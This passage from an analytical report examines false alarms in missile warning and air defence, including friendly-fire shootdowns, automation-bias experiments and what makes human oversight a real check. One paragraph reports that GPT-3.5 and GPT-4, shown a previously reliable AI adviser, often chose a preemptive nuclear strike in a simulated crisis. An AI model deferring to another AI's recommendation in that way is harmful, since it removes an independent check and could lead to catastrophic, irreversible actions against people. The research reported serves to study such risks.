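A more serious objection is that countries might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. If each side can see the other's missiles, the one that finishes first has a temporary advantage, so each has a reason to start early. Podvig accepts this and thinks such a race could be worse than the danger that taking the missiles off alert was meant to remove.

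Podvig is also sceptical of smaller measures. Leaders could break a promise not to launch on warning once a warning seemed serious enough. Cutting each side to 500 warheads on alert would not make Russia feel safer, because Podvig calculates that fewer of its missiles would survive a first strike than in 2005. Repairing Russia's warning system might make a mistaken launch more likely if its operators trusted it more than its performance justified. This last argument is speculative, since better sensors could also help operators see that no attack was under way.

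Podvig proposes that both countries keep all their missiles off alert most of the time without revealing when. A missile that is off alert cannot be launched by accident, whether or not anyone else knows its status. The missiles would still deter an attack, because an enemy that could never be sure they were off alert would have to assume they were ready. Neither country would need a treaty or inspections.

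Lewis (2005), in *Dangers of Accidental Missile Launch*, doubted that the secret would be kept. If one side detected, or wrongly concluded, that the other was putting missiles back on alert, the crisis could get worse, with no inspectors to offer reassurance. Lewis also reported a colleague's concern that a country's own military would take the order to restore the missiles as a sign that its leaders were preparing for war, with unpredictable results.

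These criticisms apply mainly to crises. Most of the benefit of Podvig's plan would come in ordinary times, when an alarm is almost certainly false. This benefit is considerable, but leaders would probably put the missiles back on alert in a crisis, just when they were most likely to believe a false alarm.

Von Hippel has given up on changing how the military operates the silo-based missiles and wants to abolish them. Their replacement, due around 2030, is late and far over budget, and he sees this as a rare chance to persuade Congress. Without the missiles, a president would no longer have to decide whether to launch them before incoming warheads arrived. The United States would also have none to put back on alert in a race, although Russia would still have its own. An attacker would no longer need to aim at some 400 silos, so the United States would depend more heavily on its submarines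 staying hidden.

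## Air defences that fired on the wrong aircraft

Air-defence crews have several times fired on friendly or civilian aircraft that they mistook for threats, although no country has launched nuclear missiles because of a false alarm. Like a president with a missile warning, the crews had minutes to decide and could not undo the decision. Investigators have reconstructed some of these cases almost second by second.

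### A Tornado classified as a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles with a radar and a computer, and launches its own missiles to destroy them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what an RAF board of inquiry found.

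The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew believed they were the target.

The computer had classified the track by comparing its flight path and other features with stored criteria. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. One criterion was the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft. Equipment on a friendly aircraft answers the signal automatically.

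The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The airmen had a procedure for flying without IFF, but they did not know they needed it.

The Patriot crew may have taken the lack of a reply as confirmation that the track was a missile. But the missing reply was already one of the computer's criteria, so it was not independent confirmation. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely, although the codes would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working.

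The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". Their training focused more on generic threats than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. A press report in the AI Incident Database calls the crew inexperienced, while the board found them fully trained. Both may be true, but more of the same training would not have taught them to question the computer's classification.

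The board wanted much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq. The reason is that when real attacks are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose coalition aircraft pass a battery 100 times a day, one in 100 has a failed transponder, and one in ten of those descends like a missile. The computer will then misclassify an aircraft about once every ten days. If the enemy fires an anti-radiation missile at the battery once every 100 days, only one such alarm in 11, or about 9 per cent, will be real. Even if losing the battery would be five times as bad as destroying a friendly aircraft, the crew should fire only when the probability that the alarm is real is above about 17 per cent.

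Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin 2004). The air-defence crew had followed its self-defence rules, but the board concluded that those rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

### Automatic and autonomous operation

Patriot has an automatic mode, in which the computer fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it (known as having a "human on the loop"). In the Tornado case, however, the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile.

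The board used the word "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters. The word has caused some confusion, because FlightGlobal (2004) describes the system as operating in autonomous mode, which could suggest that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and its crew had only a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. The board thought a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

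A Patriot also killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 during the 2003 war (Up in the Sky, *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18*, 2026). *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) cites the aircraft lost to Patriots in 2003 as errors that happened despite human operators in the loop. This is true of the Tornado, but the British board did not investigate the F/A-18, so its findings can't show whether a person approved that shot.

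On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with two missiles, which it fired only after its captain had turned a firing key. One of the ship's close-range guns was set to engage aircraft automatically, but its "hold fire" setting was on.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The airliner, an Airbus carrying 290 people on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport in southern Iran that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and recorded the data on tape. The tapes are the main evidence in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

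According to the tapes, the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It was flying at about 380 knots inside a civilian air corridor, and its transponder was sending a code in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to work that out.

The crew decided that the airliner was an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. One operator had briefly received a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His device sent identification requests only to aircraft within a chosen area, and that area did not move with the aircraft he had selected. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far, so the reply could have come from a military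 aircraft on the ground. The Aegis system never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

The same operator also checked the airline schedule, but the flight was 27 minutes late, which may be why checking it didn't reveal his mistake. Another officer stood up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the label stayed the same.

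When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a crew member passing information to the commanders began reporting that it was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have checked the reports on the console in front of him, but he passed them on unchecked. He later said he "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers was watching the boats on a large screen that could not show altitude. He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the aircraft, and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

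Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. This happens when people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Fogarty also thought the crew member might have called out the decreasing distances and others might have mistaken them for altitudes. Several witnesses remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet when the missiles were launched, but the aircraft was then at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing. They may have been remembering a reading from about half a minute after the missiles hit, when the aircraft fell through 7,800 feet.

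*The Fog of War*, a later history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, attributes more of the mistake to the computer. It says Rogers asked about the aircraft by its first track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of track 4474, but by then the computer had given that number to an American jet far away, and the airliner was now 4131.

Fogarty's timeline partly supports this explanation. About two minutes before the missiles were fired, an operator selected track 4474 and saw an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. Crew members later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, much closer to this aircraft's speed than to the airliner's real one. But track 4474 left the system about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so it cannot explain the final reports of a descent. The sensors gave correct data, which the crew misread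 or ignored, but the reused track number and the lack of altitude on the large screen made it easier to misjudge the airliner.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist's view is more convincing, because Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile, and thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data.

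The crew's experience also gave them a misleading picture of the traffic. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area in one week that July, but airliners seldom did anything that led a ship to challenge them. Aircraft from Bandar Abbas were harder to judge, because fighters flew from there too and Iran had sent up aircraft during a sea battle in April.

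The frigate USS Sides was about 18 nautical miles away, and its captain judged the aircraft to be an airliner. According to the Navy history, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture. The radar picture was good, but he was relying on the crew to read it correctly.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down a Boeing 737 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq. It expected retaliation, and Guard units near the airport were on the highest alert. After giving misleading accounts, Iran admitted that it had shot down the airliner by mistake.

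The unit that fired was a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. Its operator had to align the system with north so that the display would show true directions. Iran's civil aviation authority said in 2020 that human error had left the alignment wrong by 107 degrees, DW reported.

The 107-degree error explains what the operator saw. Iran's *Factual Report* describes a target at 250 degrees, in the west-south-west, on a course of 52 degrees, towards the north-east. This target would have looked like a missile approaching from the direction of Iraq. Subtracting 107 degrees from both figures puts the target at 143 degrees, in the south-east, on a course of 305 degrees, towards the north-west. The airport was to the south-east, so the corrected position fits an airliner that had just taken off.

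The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* points out that the misalignment did not affect altitude or speed readings, so the operator might still have noticed that the target was climbing. The report is not entirely consistent about how much this would have helped. It says that an operator using a Tor properly should be able to tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, but also that the system cannot easily do this by itself. The Tor's IFF may not have been able to communicate with a civilian transponder.

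The operator had little time, because a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h would have crossed the system's 12 to 16 km range in about a minute.

Iran's military had approved the flight's departure, and its rules required the operator to contact a coordination centre before firing. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) reports Iran's claim that the operator notified his command about the target. Iran says communications then failed and that he fired without permission. A Guard commander blamed an overloaded network. The Canadians found this plausible but noted that an outage should have affected other units too.

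The rule apparently depended on the operator's obedience, because nothing in the equipment stopped him from firing without an answer from the centre. His commanders were supposed to provide a second judgement, with a list of civilian flights to check against.

Iran says the unit became misaligned when it moved 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. FlightGlobal reports that four more airliners took off safely between 5:00 and 5:39. Iran says the system was on standby until 6:07, five minutes before Flight 752 left. This would explain why the operator did not fire at the other flights, but the Canadians found it hard to believe at a time of such high alert. They think the unit had probably been operating for about six hours, during which nine flights left the airport. If so, its commanders had several chances to notice that departing aircraft were appearing in the wrong place.

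Canada's Transportation Safety Board called the misalignment plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021, *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*). Iran excluded the military's actions from its safety investigation, so the operator's training and supervision remain largely unknown. The geometry makes the misalignment credible, but the claim that communications failed depends almost entirely on Iran's own account.

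### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake. A day later, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the incident no longer considered ground fire the leading theory and suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter.

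The Wall Street Journal, citing three sources, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, one at each of three US F-15Es. Reuters could not confirm this, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that six months later, the US Congressional Research Service still counted the three losses as friendly fire.

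If the newspaper's sources are right, no automated battery chose these targets. The former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first check IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, identify the aircraft by sight. Even a missing reply would not justify firing without some sign of hostile intent. The former pilot thought heat-seeking missiles had probably hit the F-15Es from behind.

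A machine may still have contributed. *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (Antena 3, 2026) reports that, according to the Journal's sources, Kuwaiti forces were on high alert during a drone attack and declared the American jets hostile when they appeared on radar. The pilot may have relied on the radar reading of officers on the ground, if they passed that label on, or may have misidentified the jets alone through an error of judgement under stress. Until investigators publish their findings, the case counts as a false identification but not as evidence about automation.

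An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command blamed another American aircraft in its preliminary assessment. Central Command has not said what role, if any, an automated system played.

### A person without time or information

People decided to fire at the Tornado and at both airliners, but they did not work as an independent check because none of them had a separate source that could expose the mistake in time. The Patriot crew saw the computer's label, Rogers heard his crew's version of the data, and the Tor operator saw a misaligned display.

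Suppose a computer labels ten friendly aircraft a year as missiles, and an operator who sees only the label approves attacks on nine of them. With a link to air-traffic control, the operator could catch eight of the ten errors, but each check would take two minutes. If only a quarter of the alarms left enough time for a check, the operator would catch about two errors and still approve about seven attacks, compared with about two attacks if every alarm left enough time.

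Crews fired in all of these cases, but crews who correctly hold their fire are seldom investigated, so the cases do not show that human approval is useless. None of the 150 radio challenges in the month before Flight 655 was followed by the loss of an airliner.

These cases do not show that a machine would have done better alone. A Patriot in automatic mode would have misidentified the Tornado in the same way and might have fired sooner. Aegis had the right altitude for Flight 655, but a simple rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that did not respond to warnings and came within ten miles would also have destroyed it. The pilot probably was not listening to the emergency frequency the ship was using, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

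Waiting did not help Rogers either. He had announced he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off, partly because the ship had not detected an F-14's radar. The aircraft was covering about six miles a minute, so waiting until it was about ten miles away gave him roughly another minute and a half. That was long enough for someone to read the altitude from a console, but instead he began to hear reports that the aircraft was descending.

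## Why people defer to machines or ignore them

Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is following a wrong prompt when better evidence is available, as the Patriot crew did when it accepted a wrong label from a computer and shot down the Tornado. An error of omission is missing a problem because no prompt came. Some of the staff who planned the strike on Minab made this error when they assumed a record was current because their software had not flagged it. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right, sometimes because it has been wrong before.

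### When relying on a machine is reasonable

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. By that definition, someone who follows a machine and turns out to be wrong isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a detector classifies 98 of 100 aircraft correctly, and an officer working alone gets 90 right. If the officer always accepts the detector's answer, he or she makes two mistakes instead of ten, so accepting it is sensible if there is no time for anything else.

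Suppose a ten-second radio call can identify any aircraft for certain. If the officer and the detector never get the same aircraft wrong, they disagree about 12 of the 100, and 12 calls would correct every mistake. An officer who has time to call but accepts the detector's answer instead is relying on it too much. To detect automation bias, an experiment therefore has to give people a better source than the machine and see whether they use it.

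### The flight simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran such experiments in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Her report to NASA, *Automation*, describes one in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for 100 events that required pressing a button. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid was imperfect and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

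| Type of event | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

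The aid improved the students' total score because it helped on many more events than it spoiled, though Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits. The aid's value also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The students gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it failed. If a mistake where the aid failed did twice as much harm as one where it was right, the students would have been better off without it.

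The students estimated that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so they were not following it out of a belief that it was infallible. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots make these errors too. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews research in which pilots said a false automated alert would not make them shut down an engine, but then shut one down in a simulator after such an alert. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots often "remembered" seeing evidence that had not been there. The witnesses on the Vincennes who recalled a wrong altitude may have done something similar. An operator's sincere account of having checked is therefore weak evidence unless recordings support it.

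### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's and practised five times. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. After most answers, they received a suggestion from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

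Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from AI, the chance of changing was 20 per cent for people who knew least about the technology, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in it and 16 per cent for those with the most. Their explanation is that people with a little knowledge are confident about AI without knowing its limits. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small, and few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

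Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer could correct a mistake as well as introduce one. Another measure is the share of changes between right and wrong answers that were improvements. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share was about half for those who knew little about AI and nearly 70 per cent for those who knew a lot. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped them decide when to follow the advice.

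People in the survey also deferred to human advisers. When told the adviser had completed extensive training and testing, they changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI. When told the adviser was still in training, they changed their answers more often for the AI. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to anyone who seems qualified.

### An AI that reports an attack

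A small experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a position like Petrov's in 1983. They worked through five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

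One group had only the indicators. The other two also received risk assessments that they believed came from an AI system. One of these groups received reliable assessments in all four early crises, while the other received one that was obviously much too high. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a preemptive strike.

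Of the 35 people who had seen only reliable AI assessments, 11 launched (31.4 per cent), compared with 3 of the 34 without AI (8.8 per cent) and 4 of the 44 who had seen the AI fail (9.1 per cent). The effect therefore amounts to about eight of the 113 participants.

Giving the AI some weight was reasonable after four good assessments. But this assessment used the same 25 indicators that the participants could read, so it was not independent confirmation. Even if the 67 per cent had been correct, it would have been far short of the near certainty that a nuclear launch requires. No group in the experiment received the same advice from a person, so the results cannot show how much of the effect was due to the adviser being a machine.

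The researcher also gave the task to two language models that are now long out of date, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per condition. Without the AI's advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With an adviser that had been reliable until then, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of its ten runs and GPT-4 in four. A second model added to check the first may therefore simply defer to it.

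### Cognitive surrender to language models

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer without thinking the question through. Their 2026 paper reports experiments with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

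In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven problems, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. For each problem, the experimenters had secretly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent right. Those with access got 71 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

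People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because many of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy of about 14 percentage points is a better measure, though it understates the effect on those who used the chatbot, because people consulted it on only about half of the problems. As in Skitka's experiment, access to the machine still helped on average. If the chatbot's answers had been right and wrong equally often, people with access to it would have scored about 51 per cent, better than people did without it.

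Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes the Wharton finding as people relying on AI even when they know it is wrong. The experiments don't show this, and the increase in confidence suggests that most people did not know the AI was wrong. The article also reports a February 2026 Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's normal conversational style made people more confident but brought them "no closer to the truth".

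The models can also bring benefits to weigh against these dangers. Stein cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4's advice on patients with chest pain raised accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another.

### Whether lay people can stand in for officers

Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are suitable participants, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to think the public would do the task differently. That may be true of a task that takes a few minutes to learn, but it is less convincing for missile warning. Warning officers know the equipment's past failures and have judged many possible threats, while participants in the North Korea experiment had seen the AI make only four assessments. But training can also increase deference, as the Army's instruction to "trust the Patriot system" may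 have done.

Research on other professionals helps fill the gap. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so expertise reduced automation bias but did not remove it. Stein's review reaches a similar conclusion. In the clinical studies it covers, doctors changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

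Experience may even increase errors of omission, since someone who has used a reliable system for years has had little reason to watch for its failures. In one study, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to these errors. From cases involving cars, airliners and air defences, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that knowledgeable people can make obvious errors.

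The survey experiments are therefore good evidence that people can defer to a faulty machine, and reasonable evidence about what makes them do it more often. They are a poor guide to how often a trained officer would defer. No experiment can reproduce the stakes of a real alarm, which might make an officer check more carefully or make it harder to think clearly.

### When false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

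People can be right to ignore an alarm, as local health officials were with BioWatch alerts. The danger is that people will stop responding to alarms that are still worth acting on, which is often called the cry-wolf effect.

Tornado warnings are a good test, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that those in areas with more false alarms killed and injured more people, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false, roughly the difference between a typical area and a fairly bad one, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

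*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect on behaviour in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. People's beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual false alarm rate in their county. Neither that rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they took shelter.

Both findings could be right if people shelter less often than they report. The casualty figures don't show why people were hurt or killed, and tornadoes that are hard to forecast may also be deadlier for other reasons. The surveys asked about behaviour directly but relied on people to describe it accurately. It is therefore uncertain whether false alarms cause people to ignore tornado warnings, though the rise in casualties is large enough to take seriously.

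The effect is clearer in the laboratory. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Participants whose automated adviser gave many false alarms followed its advice less and made worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. These results may differ from the surveys partly because participants learned the result of each decision at once. A resident may hear only a few warnings a year and never find out whether there was a tornado a few miles away.

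A resident who expects most warnings to be false can still have good reason to take shelter, because going to the basement needlessly does so little harm that even a very small chance of real danger justifies it.

### Distrust after a single mistake

People may also reject a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still performs better than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which popularised the term, describes experiments in which participants could base their forecasts on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a person.

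The thesis experiment may contain an example of this. Participants who had seen one bad assessment did not follow the AI's false warning in the fifth crisis, and the author concluded that exposure to a failure protects people from automation bias. But the experiment tested this only with a false warning. A participant who had decided to ignore the AI completely would have passed that test, and might also have ignored a true warning.

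Some loss of trust was justified. Someone who starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely should put the chance that the next assessment will be good at 83 per cent after four good assessments, and at 67 per cent after three good and one bad. The participants' launch rate fell by much more, to about the level of people who had no AI. They may have become more discerning or begun ignoring the AI, and telling which would have required another crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were unclear.

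The same person may defer to a machine in one case and dismiss it in another. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers took part in a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants trusted the AI when it supported their views and dismissed it when it did not. The workshop was a discussion exercise, not a controlled experiment. This behaviour would be especially harmful with warning systems, which are most useful when they contradict what people already believe.

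### What reduces deference

Having an AI explain its answers has had disappointing results. Stein describes a large randomised study in which clinicians judged written cases with an AI's help. When the AI was systematically biased, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked alone. When it also explained its answers, the fall was 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. An explanation helps only if it lets the reader see the mistake, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may make that answer more convincing.

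Telling people how far to trust a system can have little effect. Describing the AI in Horowitz and Kahn's survey as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. A probability for the particular case seems more useful. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants followed advice more often and made better decisions when they also saw the chance of freezing. Those probabilities were reliable, but badly calibrated ones could mislead people just as bad recommendations do.

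Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Three had no effect on either kind of error: adding a second person, displaying the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions, and telling students during training that they must check every instruction. Students who were taught about automation bias, with examples of both errors, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. People can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but to catch events the aid misses, they have to watch the gauges all the time.

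Showing people real failures during training may work better than describing them. According to Stein, aviation research suggests this, although the bias does not disappear. The thesis experiment points the same way, but it could not detect excessive distrust.

Holding people accountable has produced mixed results. Mosier and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, because careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

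The largest improvement in the language-model experiments came from combining money with feedback. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also accepted more of its right answers (92.2 per cent compared with 87.6), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong answers. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Missile-warning officers can get only half of this feedback, because they soon learn when an alarm was false but have never had one confirmed by a nuclear attack.

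### Overload and blind spots in nuclear decisions

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that reducing deference to wrong answers would not be enough, because AI can deliver reports faster than leaders can absorb them, and leaders may misjudge even accurate ones. One reason for such misjudgment is "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

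In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and prevent any more American troop deaths. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent of participants preferred it to continuing the ground war. In a separate group, 27.6 per cent preferred a strike that would kill 2 million. Participants then saw both strikes side by side, and support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent. But support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

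This is good evidence that people can understand a casualty figure without giving it much weight, and that the choice of options can change a decision even when every fact is correct. People who give the figure too little weight would underestimate the harm of a mistaken launch, so their action threshold would be too low and they would act on too little evidence. A program that drafts a leader's options could push a decision either way without including a false statement.

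The experiment did not involve AI, and it did not vary how much information people received or how quickly they received it. Slovic and Lin's claim about overload therefore rests more on argument and on cases such as the false report about the Chinese ship. Shaw and Nave's second experiment partly supports the claim. A 30-second limit worsened people's own reasoning, reducing the share of problems they solved without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time.

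## What a person in the loop needs

An officer's approval is a formality if the officer sees only a computer's conclusion, has a few seconds to respond and expects trouble for refusing.

One way to tell whether an officer's review is a real check or a formality is to compare how often the officer approves true alarms and false ones. Suppose an officer approves 97 per cent of true alarms and 95 per cent of false ones. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, approval multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 97/95, or about 1.02, so a commander learns almost nothing from it. If another officer approves 95 per cent of true alarms and 19 per cent of false ones, approval multiplies the odds by five, though this officer refuses slightly more true alarms.

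### Conditions for a real check

To do better than the machine, an officer needs information that the machine did not supply. In November 1979, officers at Strategic Air Command had data directly from the sensors and used it to reject the warning on NORAD's display. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little beyond the missing IFF reply, which the computer had already taken into account.

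The officer also needs time to use the information and must know how the equipment goes wrong. Petrov knew that his satellites were new and unreliable, while the US Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust their system.

An officer in the loop needs the authority to refuse, because without it the officer can only comment. On the USS Vincennes, an officer warned that the aircraft might be an airliner, but the warning did not change the decision to fire.

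A reasonable refusal should also carry no penalty. Suppose an officer expects a reprimand for approving a false alarm and the end of a career for refusing a true one, and counts these losses as 1 and 9. By the threshold formula, it is then in the officer's own interest to approve any alarm with more than a 10 per cent chance of being real, even if the action needs a 99 per cent chance to be justified. Commanders can still punish carelessness, but they should judge a refusal by the evidence the officer had at the time, not by the outcome.

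### Design principles and their costs

The live system should automatically reject any data marked as a test, because people under pressure may overlook a label. The simulated attack of 1979 spread because the live system handled it like any other warning. Keeping test data out usually requires a second set of equipment, which NORAD had requested but not received. Marking data also creates a new way to miss a real attack, because if someone leaves a terminal in test mode, the live system will reject real warnings from it.

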